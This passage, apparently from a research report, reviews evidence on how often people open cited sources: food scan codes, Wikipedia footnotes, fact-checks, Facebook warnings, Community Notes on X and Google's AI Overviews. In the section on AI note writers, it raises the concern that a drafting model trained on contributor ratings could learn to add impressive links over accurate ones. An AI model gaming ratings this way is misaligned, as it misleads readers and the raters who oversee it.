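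For people who reach the information, a scan code seems to work as well as print. Li and Messer found that people responded to the information in similar ways however they received it. The main drawback of a code is therefore that fewer people see the information. A printed line can also inform people who weren't looking for it, as the front labels did in the experiment by Bix and colleagues, whereas a code informs only people who scan it.

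The European team concluded that codes also left people with less accurate knowledge of the products, but the regressions support this only weakly. When participants recalled the details of their last few choices, codes led to larger errors about the date on the package, but the differences for weight and calories were too small to distinguish from chance. One likely reason is that many people don't read or remember the printed version either. Codes also slowed each choice by about one to two seconds.

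The evidence is less clear on who loses most when facts are behind a scan code. In the department's study, 24% of online participants earning under $25,000 mentioned trouble with scanning equipment, compared with 8% to 10% of those earning over $75,000. In the European experiment, age, education and income made no detectable difference to scanning. But everyone in that experiment was already online and only had to click, so it tested people's willingness to look without the equipment problem.

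Manufacturers have a reasonable case for codes as an addition to the label. A web page has room for translations and sourcing details, and a crowded package is hard to read. The eye-tracking results partly support them, since few people will read the twentieth line of a table if most stop after five. But the results also suggest printing the few facts that matter most and leaving the rest to the code, and the European Commission's *Evaluating consumers' willingness and ability to use digital food information* concludes that codes are "not an adequate substitute" for printing.

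Louisiana, by contrast, now requires a QR code on foods that contain any of 44 listed ingredients, such as certain dyes and sweeteners. The package must also carry a notice that scanning the code gives information about the ingredients. This notice is better than "Scan here for more food information", although shoppers and shop staff in the department's study tended to overlook the words around the code. The Consumer Brands Association hopes that AI assistants will help shoppers use the information, for instance by comparing the full ingredient list with their allergies, but shoppers would still have to scan the product first.

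## Links under claims: Wikipedia references, fact-checks and shared news

A Wikipedia reader can get from a claim to its source in a click or two, without the phone a shopper needs to follow a scan code. On a computer, resting the cursor on a footnote number opens a pop-up that names the source, and for about 80% of references the title is a link. Under Wikipedia's rules, readers should be able to check that information comes from a reliable source, so its footnotes are a fair test of whether people follow a convenient link from a claim to its support.

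### What readers do with footnotes

The finding that readers click a reference in about one page view in 300 comes from logs that recorded much more than clicks. For four weeks in autumn 2018, and again in spring 2019, Piccardi and colleagues ran code in readers' browsers that reported five actions:

- resting the cursor on a footnote number for more than a second
- clicking the number, which jumps to the list of references
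- clicking a link in that list
- jumping back up to the text
- clicking an outside link elsewhere on the page

The code also sampled a third of all page loads, which served as the denominator. The team excluded bots and anyone who had edited an article, because editors look at references as part of their work.

The 0.29% rate covers only pages with at least one linked reference, and it counts a view once no matter how many references the reader clicked. The chance that a reader opens the source for one particular sentence is therefore much lower. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web*, used the same logs to calculate click rates for individual links and found an average of 0.03% for references, or about one click for every 3,300 times a page displayed the link.

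Readers look at the citation more often than they open the source. On computers, they hovered over a footnote in 1.4% of page views and clicked a reference in 0.56%. When they clicked the footnote number, their next recorded action was a click on a reference 34% of the time. Phones have no cursor, so readers tap the number to see the citation, and only 0.5% of those taps led straight to a click on a reference. Most phone readers who looked at a citation apparently wanted nothing more from it.

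### Doubt or missing information

Readers click references at higher rates on short and low-quality articles. Piccardi and colleagues think this is because those articles lack information, not because readers distrust them. Distrust would suggest that readers use footnotes to check claims they doubt. The quality grades come from a software model that relies heavily on an article's length and structure and doesn't measure accuracy. To separate quality from length, the team matched 198,000 pairs of articles that were similar in topic, popularity and number of references and differed in length by no more than 10%. The lower-graded article in a pair still tended to get more clicks. The remaining differences were in features such as the number of images and sections, or whether the article had an infobox (the summary table beside the text). A page with fewer of these features might look less trustworthy,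 so the comparison can't rule out distrust as a reason for the clicks.

The fall in reference clicks on articles that grew is better evidence. Among 120,000 articles that became longer between the two logging periods while staying about as popular, the fall was significant once an article had grown by 17% or more. Extra paragraphs give readers more information but do little to make an existing sentence more believable.

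Readers' choice of references also suggests mostly curiosity. The team compared each clicked reference with the nearest unclicked one on the same page, which holds the reader and the article constant. Readers preferred references about births, marriages, deaths and recent events and, on science pages, those containing "free" or "pdf". They tended to skip references about awards and career moves, probably because the article had already given the whole fact. Doubt fits one result better, since the word in the sentence before the footnote that best predicted a click was "greatest", which may well make a reader wonder who made the claim. However, the words predicted clicks only slightly better than chance, so none of these patterns explains much.

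Wikipedia readers do click links to outside sites, but they click references much less than other links. English Wikipedia sent 43.1 million clicks to outside sites in a month, according to Piccardi and colleagues' 2021 study. References made up 56% of the outside links but received a third of the clicks. Links to the official website of an article's subject had an average click rate of 2.47%, about 80 times the rate for references. Some readers come from a search engine only to find such a link, and readers of the article on Library Genesis, a file-sharing site, clicked through in 47% of visits. Official links sit in the infobox near the top of the page, which explains part of the gap, but probably a small part. Links in the top fifth of the main text had a rate of 0.20%, against 0.14% for links in the main text generally.

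Most reference clicks are therefore probably searches for more information, although the logs contain no reasons and can't settle the question.

### Medical pages

Readers should have more reason to check medical claims than most others. Maggio, Steinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Reader engagement with medical content on Wikipedia*, compared 34,324 medical pages with the rest of the English edition over 32 days in 2019. The table shows the number of page views per action, so a lower number means readers took that action more often. Outside clicks include clicks on any link that leaves Wikipedia.

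| Action | Medical pages | Rest of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Resting the cursor on a link, all devices | 120.5 | 203.5 |
| Resting the cursor on a link, desktop | 42.7 | 92.6 |
| Outside click, all devices | 227.6 | 146.7 |
| Outside click, desktop | 110.0 | 107.0 |
| Outside click, mobile | 488.5 | 203.4 |

Medical readers looked at citations more often and clicked through to outside sites less often. Maggio and colleagues conclude that these readers use the citation itself to judge the article. This is plausible for doctors and students, who can tell a good deal from a journal's name, the year and whether the source is a review of many studies. Readers can spot a weak or outdated source from its citation, but they can't tell whether the source supports the sentence, so reading the citation alone is only a partial check.

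Some of the pattern has simpler explanations. Medical pages are 70% longer than other pages and have about two and a half times as many outside links, so a cursor is more likely to land on one, by accident or on purpose. Desktop rates of outside clicks are nearly equal, so the gap comes almost entirely from phones. Official websites get 23% of all outside clicks from Wikipedia, but a disease doesn't have an official website. If medical pages received none of those clicks, that alone would account for nearly two-thirds of the gap.

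Paywalls may also deter people. Only 22.1% of the citations to medical research on these pages had a label saying that the source was free to read, but readers were no more likely to click those links than the others. Maggio and colleagues suggest that people won't start clicking more until they expect most links to be free.

### Fact-checks reach few of the people who need them

A Wikipedia footnote is beside the claim, but a fact-check is usually on a different site from the false story. The story's publisher has no reason to link to the fact-check, so readers have to come across it or look for it.

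In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020) measured how often they do. They used desktop and laptop browsing records from 7 October to 14 November 2016 for 2,525 Americans, recruited by the survey company YouGov, who had agreed to be tracked. Their list of untrustworthy sites came from earlier research and consisted mainly of publishers that journalists and fact-checkers had caught spreading false stories.

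Among American adults, 44.3% visited at least one untrustworthy site, and 25.3% read at least one article on PolitiFact, Snopes, FactCheck.org or the Washington Post's Fact Checker. About 42% of those who visited an untrustworthy site also read a fact-check, compared with 12% of everyone else. Heavy news reading probably explains this, since the heaviest readers of ordinary news also visited the largest number of untrustworthy sites.

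For 111 participants, the researchers could match an article they had read to a fact-check that debunked it. Only three of them (2.7%) read that fact-check. With numbers this small, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 8%. Few people searched for more information either. Google was among the next pages opened, within 30 seconds, after 2.0% of visits to untrustworthy sites, about half the rate for ordinary news sites. Readers spent an average of 64 seconds on an untrustworthy article and 42 on an ordinary news article, so they weren't leaving in disbelief.

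The study didn't cover what people read on their phones or heard from television or friends. Even with a generous allowance for those sources, most readers of a false story didn't get the correction. The 2.7% combines the chance of seeing a link to the fact-check with the chance of opening it, so it isn't an opening rate in the sense used for Wikipedia. Most of the 111 may never have seen a link.

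### Ratings beside the link

The browser extension NewsGuard shows reliability ratings beside links to news sites. Its journalists score each site out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether it corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. Sites that score 60 or more get a green shield, and those that score less get a red one. Clicking the shield opens a fuller account of the site's reliability.

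In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested the extension on Americans in the summer of 2020. They offered a randomly chosen group an incentive to install it, surveyed 3,337 people before and after, and recorded the browsing of 968 of them. After three to four weeks, the group offered the incentive read no less news from unreliable sites than the other group, and was no better at telling true from false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The samples were large enough to detect small effects, so this is fairly strong evidence that the extension makes little or no difference on average.

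The result is weaker evidence about the reviews behind the shields, because Aslett and colleagues couldn't observe how often people saw a shield and don't report in their main results how many opened a review. Exposure was probably low. More than 65% of the tracked participants hadn't visited any unreliable sites in the weeks beforehand, and the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, where several shields could appear at once.

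The extension may have helped the tenth of participants whose news came from the least reliable sites. Their average reliability score rose by 5.4% while the extension worked and by 8.6% in the two weeks after its free version stopped showing ratings. Aslett and colleagues think people may have learned which sites to avoid. But the team looked at this group only after the main results showed no effect, and it had only about 100 people, so chance is also a reasonable explanation.

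Even a reader who opened every review would have learned about publishers, not particular claims, which may be why beliefs didn't change. False claims about COVID-19 that people hear from a friend or on television also have no shield.

### When the warning covers the post

Facebook has put warnings over posts that its fact-checking partners rated false. In April 2020 the company said that it displayed warnings on about 40 million posts about COVID-19 during March, and that people who saw a warning didn't view the content 95% of the time.

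That figure may be a sign that warnings work, but it doesn't show whether people checked the claim. The warning covered the false post, and the fact-checkers explained what was wrong with it in a separate article. People who left the post covered may have read that article or may have just scrolled past. The 5% who uncovered the post may include the most careful readers, who wanted to see the claim before deciding whether the warning was fair.

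The 95% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people would have opened the posts anyway. *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* (Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner, 2021) gives a rough baseline. American users clicked on about 6% of the links they saw in posts, and on about 8% to 9% of those that fact-checkers rated false, counting views both before and after the rating. If 5% is comparable with 8% or 9%, the warnings cut viewing by somewhat less than half, which would be worthwhile but much less than 95% suggests. The comparison is loose because the 95% figure also covers photos and videos that people would otherwise have seen without clicking. For those, the warnings probably prevented far more viewing.

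### Sharing without opening

Facebook users shared links without clicking them about 75% of the time, Penn State University reports. A team led by Penn State's S. Shyam Sundar used data from Facebook's parent company, Meta, to analyse more than 35 million links that users shared widely between 2017 and 2020.

Bailey and colleagues had found that only about 42% of shares came without a click in an earlier version of the same data. The difference probably comes from the denominator. The data have one column for shares and another for shares without a click, and Bailey and colleagues added the two as if they were separate groups. Facebook's *Private environment data tables*, which documents the data, defines the first column as the number of users who shared the link, with no condition about clicking. If that column already includes the unopened shares, adding the two counts them twice. For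 example, if 100 people share a link and 73 of them haven't opened it, the correct figure is 73 out of 100, or 73%, but double counting makes it 73 out of 173, or 42%. Correcting this would bring the two studies into rough agreement, and the higher figure is the better one to use.

Someone who reads a story on a newspaper's own site and then posts the address may never click the link on Facebook, so a share without a click doesn't always mean the article went unread. Eugene Cho Snyder, a co-author of the study, acknowledges in the New Jersey Institute of Technology's article *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* that people may study some posts by other means before sharing them. But reading elsewhere would have to be extremely common to bring the 75% figure below half. The team also analysed only links with more than 2,395 shares, because the noise that Meta adds to protect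 privacy distorts smaller counts. The result may therefore not hold for less widely shared links.

People were more likely to share political links unopened than neutral ones, and more likely still when the content matched their own politics. Checking would need to work the other way, since people are least likely to examine a claim unprompted when it suits them. Users shared 2,969 links that fact-checkers had rated false more than 41 million times without opening them, an average of about 14,000 times each. But people seem to have opened false links about as often as other links before sharing them. In Bailey and colleagues' data, the proportion shared unopened was about 40% for links rated false and 42% for all links, by their method of counting.

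Sundar points out that users may assume the people in their network have already vetted what they share. If so, sharing an article without reading it does more harm than skipping a Wikipedia source. The Wikipedia reader only misses a chance to correct their own belief, but the person who shares an unread article gives friends a reason to trust it without opening it.

### Asking people to read first

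Sundar suggests adding friction, such as making people confirm that they have read an article before they share it. Twitter had already tried a milder version in June 2020, when it began asking some Android users whether they would like to open an article before retweeting it (Nieman Lab, 2020). It later added a reminder that "headlines don't tell the full story", but users could still retweet without opening the article.

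That September Twitter announced that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that 33% more people opened an article before retweeting it. Some people opened the article and then decided not to retweet it. TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective* reports these results and Twitter's plan to extend the prompt to all users.

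Both figures are relative increases, and Twitter didn't publish the starting rates. If its users had opened a quarter of the articles they shared, as Facebook's did, a 33% increase would still leave two-thirds of shared articles unopened. The proportional gain was larger in Ofcom's experiment, where a well-timed prompt more than doubled the share of people who opened a platform's rules. But that share started at 3%, and a very low rate is easier to double.

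The figures also don't measure how much anyone read. Some people may have opened the article only to make the prompt go away. The University of Stirling's *Are you sure you want to share that?* explains that Twitter counted only clicks made on Twitter, so a subscriber who had read the whole piece in print could still get the prompt. The Next Web noted that Twitter didn't say whether the prompt reduced the sharing of false news. That would be the most useful result, because opening a well-made false article may leave someone more convinced by it.

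## Community Notes: a few contributors check and everyone else reads the result

Most people who share a link on Facebook haven't opened it there, and few readers of a false story ever see the fact-check. X, formerly Twitter, has volunteers do the checking for everyone else. In its *Community Notes* system, contributors write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's work. X displays the corrections that pass this review beneath the posts, where readers see them without clicking anything. Each note works as a label with an explanation, and most also link to a source that readers can check.

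The system began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot whose notes only participants could see. Twitter made the notes visible to all its American users in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December.

### How X decides which notes to display

A contributor can write a note of up to 280 characters on any post, and a web address counts as one character. Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Twitter at first treated the ratings as votes and accepted a note once 84% were favourable. Such a rule lets any large group of like-minded people push through the notes they agree with.

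Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, Twitter's own paper on the system, describe the algorithm that replaced the vote. It predicts how each rater will rate each note, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The overall mean reflects how readily raters call notes helpful, and the rater term is higher for lenient raters. The viewpoints are positions on a single scale. The algorithm infers them from ratings, without any information about people's politics, so two people who usually agree end up near each other. When a rater and a note are on the same side of the scale, the product of their viewpoints is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note term captures the approval that leniency and shared viewpoints don't explain.

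X displays a note if its note term is at least 0.40. A note at −0.08 or below gets the status "not helpful", and a note in between gets "needs more ratings".

The algorithm chooses all the values together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of the mean and of each rater and note term, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. Because the penalty on viewpoints is five times smaller, the algorithm tends to explain ratings by viewpoint, and a note gets a high note term only when viewpoint can't account for its ratings.

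The three invented notes below each have ten ratings. The overall mean is 0.2, and each rater has average leniency (a rater term of 0) and a viewpoint of either +1 or −1.

| Invented note | Share of ratings that are "helpful" | Note term | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten raters at +1, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.13 | No |
| B: nine raters at +1, all "helpful"; one at −1, "not helpful" | 90% | 0.29 | No |
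| C: five raters on each side, four of each five "helpful" | 80% | 0.59 | Yes |

Both sides give note C an average rating of 0.8, so its viewpoint is zero and its note term is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which the penalty lowers slightly. The two sides' ratings of note B give two equations, 1 = 0.2 + note term + note viewpoint and 0 = 0.2 + note term − note viewpoint. Adding them gives a note term of 0.3 before the penalty. The ratings of note A determine only that the note term and note viewpoint add up to 0.8. The penalty gives the note term one sixth of that sum, or 0.13. The old vote would have accepted A and B and rejected C.

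X runs this model twice. After the first run, it drops raters whose early ratings matched a note's eventual status less than 66% of the time, along with people who have written too many unhelpful notes. In the pilot, these filters removed about half of all raters. X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the public guide to the algorithm, describes a later, more complicated system with several copies of the model. Each copy uses a different subset of the ratings, such as those from countries where Community Notes is new.

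### The links inside notes

X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, but these files don't record clicks on the links in notes, and nobody appears to have published how often readers open those links. The nearest comparison is Wikipedia, where readers click about one reference per 300 page views. The rate for notes could be lower, because a note already gives readers the main point, or higher, because some readers who see a note contradict a post will want to know which is right.

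There is much better evidence on how raters respond to links. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, analysed 41,128 notes from October 2022 to June 2023, with 2.8 million ratings. Of these notes, 88.66% linked to an outside source. A note with a link had 2.33 times the odds of a helpful vote, after adjusting for the note's length and wording, the post and its author, and differences between note writers. If half of raters would find a note helpful without a link, about 70% would with one. No other feature they measured had as large an effect. These odds are for single votes, though, and a note needs votes from both sides before X displays it.

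The figure also can't show whether raters opened the links. Solovev and Pröllochs think some may lack the motivation to verify a note's claims and take the link as a reason to trust it. Just over half of the links went to news outlets, 18% to public authorities, 14% to social media posts and only 3% to fact-checking organisations. Links to fact-checking organisations raised the odds of a helpful vote the most, by 30%. Scientific papers raised them by 3%, and encyclopedias made no detectable difference. This pattern is consistent with raters not opening the links, since they can recognise a name like Snopes without reading the page. It is also consistent with raters opening them, since a fact-check is easier to follow than a journal article.

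Across all posts, raters were about 10% less likely to vote a note helpful when it linked to a site with strong political bias than when it linked to a site with little bias. On political posts, where slant presumably matters most, this difference disappeared.

Someone seems to be checking the notes carefully, whether or not raters open the links. Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's Community Notes staff. But COVID-19 vaccines are only one medical topic, with unusually good official sources, and notes on breaking news are probably less reliable.

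### Beliefs and trust

Twitter's paper also tested whether the notes change readers' minds. In an April 2022 survey of 15,935 users, some saw misleading posts alone and others saw the same posts with notes. Those who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim, and 44% of them strongly disagreed with it, compared with 29% of those who saw the posts alone. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

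The effect was larger in an earlier wave, in December 2021: 41%, against 22% for notes that the old vote would have chosen. The team used that wave to pick the best of several algorithms, so the 41% is probably too high. The survey also showed people the note and asked them questions about it, so they gave it more attention than somebody scrolling would.

However, when the researchers asked people whether the post was *accurate*, the notes made no significant difference. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that people who accept that a specific claim is wrong may still feel that the post expresses a larger truth. If they are right, a correction can convince readers that a claim is wrong without changing their general view.

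The explanation in a note seems to matter for trust. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 36 posts to 1,810 Americans. Some participants saw misleading posts with a bare flag, credited to either experts or the community, and others saw them with a written note. People trusted the notes more than the flags. This also favours putting the reason on the page, where the reader gets it without following a link.

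### Effects on how far posts spread

After the survey, Twitter ran a randomised test on its live service, showing notes to some users and the same posts without notes to others. People who saw the notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. This is strong evidence about individual decisions, but it doesn't measure the effect on a post's total reach, because each person who doesn't share the post also keeps it from their followers.

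In *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated the total effect of a displayed note on a post's reposts, likes, replies and views. They tracked these counts every five minutes for 40,074 posts from March to June 2023 on which someone had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,753 of them. For each of these, the team built a comparison from several posts whose proposed notes never appeared, weighted so that their combined history matched the noted post's up to the moment the note went up. The estimated effect is the difference between the noted post and its comparison over the next 48 hours.

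| Measure | Fall in new activity after the note appeared | Fall in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 45.7% | 11.4% |
| Likes | 43.5% | 13.0% |
| Replies | 22.9% | 7.3% |
| Views | 14.0% | 5.7% |

To test the method, the team pretended each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did, and found no effect during that hour, as it should have. The comparison posts could still differ in ways their history doesn't show. For instance, raters may have rejected some of the notes on these posts because the posts weren't misleading, and accurate posts may lose attention at a different speed.

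The fall in reposts is larger than in Twitter's own test, which fits the idea that one person's decision not to repost affects others. Chains of reposts also became shorter than those of comparison posts that had grown by the same amount.

Other researchers found no evidence that notes reduced retweets or likes of misleading posts. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) compared engagement with these posts before and after the American and worldwide launches, using every note and its post from July 2021 to April 2023. Engagement with all posts that contributors had examined, including accurate ones, did fall after the worldwide launch. But the fall disappeared when the team looked only at authors whose posts contributors had examined both before and after that launch, so it was at least partly due to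 contributors choosing different authors' posts to examine.

Most of the disagreement arises because notes appear late and on few posts. Slaughter and colleagues found that a note cut later reposts by 45.7% but total reposts by only 11.4%, which implies that about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared. Only 16.9% of the posts in that study ever got a note. If noted posts were no more popular than the others, notes would cut reposts across all the posts by about 1.9%. Noted posts may well be more popular, which would raise the figure, but an effect of a few per cent is easy to miss in data where a handful of viral posts account for much of the activity.

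Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because Chuai and colleagues also compared misleading posts that displayed a note with ones that didn't, and again found no effect. They think notes came too late to affect the early stage, when posts spread most. Their data also end in April 2023, just as the other study's begin, and notes had been getting faster. Miller and colleagues report that a later study led by Chuai found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. That is much closer to the 45.7% than to the 11.4%, so it presumably measures the effect after a note appears.

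Notes also affect authors. The same later study found that the odds of an author deleting a misleading post roughly doubled after a note. The public embarrassment doesn't seem to last, however. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable drop after a correction. There could still be a small one, but there is no sign of the large improvement one might hope for from the accounts that produce the most misleading content.

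### Why so many posts never get a note

Part of the delay is deliberate. Once a note qualifies, X holds it for at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and for up to 180 if a second model predicts it will lose its helpful status. This stops notes from appearing and then vanishing, but people keep sharing the post in the meantime. Critics have complained about the slowness, and in November 2025 X announced a pilot of a new way of adding up ratings, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

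When a note is slow to appear, the reason is rarely that nobody knows the post is misleading. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) analysed 2.2 million replies to 1,841 misleading posts and found that 99.4% of the posts had a fact-checking reply before anyone created a note. These replies had no rating system, so readers had no easy way to tell which were good.

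Most proposed notes never appear. *Faster, trusted, and more useful* (2025), a study by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, covered the 1,175,837 notes in X's public data for 2024. X displayed only 8.3% of proposed notes on average, and up to 15.2% of those that cited a fact-checking organisation, according to Poynter (2025), a journalism institute. Maldita.es has an interest in showing that fact-checkers are useful, but the ratings that Solovev and Pröllochs analysed also support this. The display rate was lower in the three days before the 2024 American election. Poynter (2024) reports that fewer than 6% of about 15,000 notes reached helpful status in that period, and only about 13% concerned the election.

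Too few ratings and too much disagreement both keep notes from appearing. In June 2026, 54% of the notes waiting for more ratings had fewer than ten, the effective minimum for display. The algorithm's requirement for agreement probably stops many of the rest. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the vote count for mayor of Los Angeles. The rumour began with a screenshot of the Associated Press website taken while the agency was updating its totals. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed the story, and contributors proposed several notes, but none passed. Maldita.es recommends lowering the agreement threshold, which would let through a greater number of accurate notes on subjects like this one, but also more of the one-sided notes that the algorithm is meant to keep out.

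Organised groups can also try to remove a note by voting against it. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine from an account called Shadow of Ezra. A note reached helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it. The account then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its status about a day later. The campaign may not have caused this, since notes also lose their status for ordinary reasons, but journalists found at least twenty similar appeals from this account and one other.

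Even a quick note misses the people who saw the post first. In July 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, said the platform would send users direct messages about posts that receive a note (Campbell 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). If the messages go to everyone who engaged with the post early, they could reach the three-quarters of reposters the note came too late for.

### Notes that AI systems write

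In September 2025, X opened Community Notes to AI note writers, programs that find posts and draft notes for human contributors to rate. Since then, the number of notes that X displays each day has risen by 86%. In June 2026, X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the displayed ones, but its notes received only 22% of the contributors' ratings.

X doesn't show the program's work to raters until it has been through several filters:

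1. The program receives posts on which users have asked for a note, or about which they have asked X's chatbot Grok whether the claim is true. A model picks the ones most likely to end up with a displayed note.
2. Two versions of Grok search the web and X, and either draft notes or decline.
3. Other models reject drafts that raters are unlikely to accept. One of them looks at screenshots of the post and of the linked pages. If a note claims that a photo comes from an earlier event, the linked page must contain exactly that photo.
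4. After submission, another model watches the ratings as they arrive and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

In June the program drafted about 240,000 notes, submitted about 40,000 and got about 3,600 displayed.

The third step is real checking, which a machine now does before any person sees the note. The general test for AI writers is much weaker. To qualify, a writer's links must work in at least 95% of its last 50 notes, but a working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

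Another concern is that X trained one of the two drafting models on what contributors had previously found helpful. Ratings are a good guide to accuracy only as far as raters check, and a link more than doubles the odds of a helpful vote whether or not anyone opens it. A system that learns from ratings could therefore learn to add impressive links more readily than correct ones. The screenshot filter and the human raters both make this less likely. But Miller and colleagues judge the notes by their ratings, so their results don't show how often the linked pages support the notes.

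Among posts that displayed a note, 42% had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that human contributors saw the AI's note, liked it and felt no need to write another. But many of these posts may never have received a human note, in which case the AI notes clearly increase coverage. Either way, on a large share of posts, human contributors now rate notes without writing any. Human notes still matter, since 30% of the posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal. Miller and colleagues also observe that people do best on topics that move fast or need more nuance.

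Community Notes was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from X, but X's own program now writes most of the notes readers see. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that six accounts run by X wrote more than 90% of AI-written notes in September 2026 and 55% of all displayed notes. By her count, about 9% of their notes earn a helpful rating, which is in line with other leading bots and worse than some prolific human writers. Miller and colleagues say their program gets the same access and submission limits as any outside writer, and that contributors still decide what appears. DiResta thinks X's main advantage is money and scale, because an outsider would have to pay to search X or use Grok and could hardly afford 240,000 drafts a month. Both can be true, since outsiders may lack the money to draft as many notes under the same rules. AI writing also hasn't fixed the shortage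 of ratings. In October 2026, 88% of all notes still needed more ratings, about the same share as in the previous three years.

DiResta's own election bot cannot always get to the original source. State and local government websites often block automated visitors, and the bot may be unable to retrieve a local official's explanation on Facebook that a person could easily read. The bot then has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker repeats the information, and it links to their report instead. A reader who follows that link still has to find the original.

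### Copies on other platforms

Meta ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States in 2025 and replaced them with its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. TikTok and YouTube have also adopted versions of the idea. Meta's guide, *Community Notes*, describes a rule much like X's, in which a note appears only when contributors who normally disagree both find it helpful. A contributor's ratings start to count after the first ten. Meta also looks for identical or nearly identical posts and asks contributors whether the note belongs on those too, so one set of ratings could cover many copies of the same false claim.

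Meta's notes began with American posts only. In its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta asked its Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, for advice on extending the notes to other countries. An algorithm that relies on agreement across one main divide may work less well in countries with several divides or few people who sign up to rate notes.

Notes also still draw on the work of professional fact-checkers. Raters reward fact-checkers more than any other source, and DiResta's bot depends on them when it can't access official pages. Good notes may therefore become harder to write if the platforms that adopt them stop paying for the fact-checks that the notes cite.

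## AI answers: how often people open the cited sources

An AI answer usually isn't reviewed before the reader sees it, whereas volunteers rate a Community Note before X shows it to everyone. The answer appears seconds after the question, and the reader can follow its links or take it on trust.

### Google's AI Overviews

People rarely open the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews. Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center analyzed 91,121 visits to Google search pages, made in March 2025 by 900 panel members who had installed tracking software. About 18% of searches produced an overview, and panel members opened a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with one. If 18% of visits also included an overview, the panel saw one roughly 16,000 times and opened a cited source about 160 times.

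The 1% figure could be too high or too low, because the team matched only the first three links, collected the overviews only in April and may have counted some clicks on ordinary results. The team also checked only the next page a person visited, so it missed anyone who opened an ordinary result first and came back for a cited source. The missed clicks probably outnumber the miscounted ones, but the true rate would reach 4% only if the team missed three clicks in four.

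The panel also opened ordinary results less often when an overview was present, in 8% of visits compared with 15% without one. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits with an overview and 16% without. Google publicly rejected the finding about ordinary results and blamed "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. Overviews appear more often on long queries and questions, and people may click less after such searches anyway, which weakens the comparison. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the wording of the query and for differences between people, and the gap remained. They acknowledge that observational data can't show that the overview caused the gap.

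### Hiding the overview from some users

A better test is to remove the overview for some people, which Agarwal and Sen (2026) did with a browser extension in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in early 2026. For one randomly chosen group, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap, while a control group saw Google as usual. More than 95% of the people in these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure, so they probably weren't clicking to please the researchers.

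In the April draft, hiding the overview on searches where Google would have shown one raised clicks to outside websites from 0.38 to 0.61 per search. In the June revision, as described by PPC Land, the figures are 0.37 and 0.62, and overviews cut outside clicks by 39.8%. The drop in the Pew data, from 15% to 8%, is of a similar size, so Google's objection probably doesn't change much. On searches that would not have produced an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

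Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google puts more than 87% of them. The effect also appeared quickly and persisted. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen told Seufert that the pair swapped the groups after two weeks and got much the same result.

Most of the lost visits had nothing to do with doubt, but they still matter for checking, because someone who opens two pages about a medicine may notice that they disagree without setting out to check anything. People who clicked through spent about as long on the pages, and went back to the results about as often, with or without overviews. This is evidence against Google's defence that overviews remove mainly low-value clicks, because the remaining visits should then have been longer.

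The 39.8% covers clicks to outside sites from anywhere on the results page, so it doesn't separate cited sources from ordinary results. In a later article for the website ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen report that cited sources accounted for about 8% of all clicks. Sen described this to Seufert as higher than Pew's figure, but Pew's 1% is a share of page visits, not clicks.

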